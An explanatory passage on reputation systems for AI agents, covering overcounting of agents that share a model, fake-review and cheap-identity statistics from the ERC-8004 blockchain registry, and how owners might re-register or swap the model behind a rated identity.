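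When several agents run on the same model, counting their reputations separately overstates the evidence for an answer they agree on. If one of them fails on a type of task, that is also evidence against the others, even if their own records are clean. MiniRep addresses the overcounting by limiting the weight of each group of copies, but this requires knowing which agents run on the same model. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry provides this information.

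### Cheap identities and swapped models

A real registry shows how difficult that may be. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents and publishing ratings of them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It launched in January 2026 and had more than 170,000 registered agents by mid-May. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the records on the three blockchains with the most activity.

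| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

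The registry does not let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Some flagged reviewers may be genuine. The low price of fake reputations is more damaging to the registry, since at these prices $10 would buy about 180 on Ethereum or 3,700 on Base. People can also create puppet accounts on forecasting sites, but software can open and run thousands of them.

*AgentValve* (2026) cites earlier research in which a single maximum rating moved the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on each blockchain studied. It proposes a system in which each agent limits how much trust it extends to the agents it deals with. An attacker's accounts then share whatever trust honest agents have extended to the group, so if honest agents have risked $500 on it in total, adding 10,000 accounts does not raise that figure.

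The ease of registering new identities also limits the penalty for a bad record. Suppose a new agent starts with a reputation of 0.50. Under the moving average, an agent with a reputation of 0.95 falls below 0.50 after seven failures in a row, and its owner then does better to register a new name. The operator can start newcomers lower or charge them for registration, but both make it harder for honest newcomers to get work.

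An owner can also change the agent behind a name. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that the owner can sell, and the owner can change the file that gives the agent's service address. The ratings stay with the identity, so an owner could build a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheaper one. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

The more weight a record gives to old tasks, the longer the switch would stay hidden. If the agent's average score drops from 0.95 to 0.60, a moving average that gives a weight of 0.9 to its previous value takes 12 tasks to fall below 0.70. A plain average over all tasks, starting with 500 at the old level, takes about 1,250 new tasks. When an honest owner upgrades to a better model, the old model's failures lower the new one's score.

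*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an authority issue each agent a certificate and that the agent sign its records with a private key. This makes new identities harder to get and lets investigators trace a suspicious record to the agent responsible. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a signature cannot guarantee that the signed data are true. A signature also doesn't show which model produced the data, since an owner can change the model and keep using the same key.
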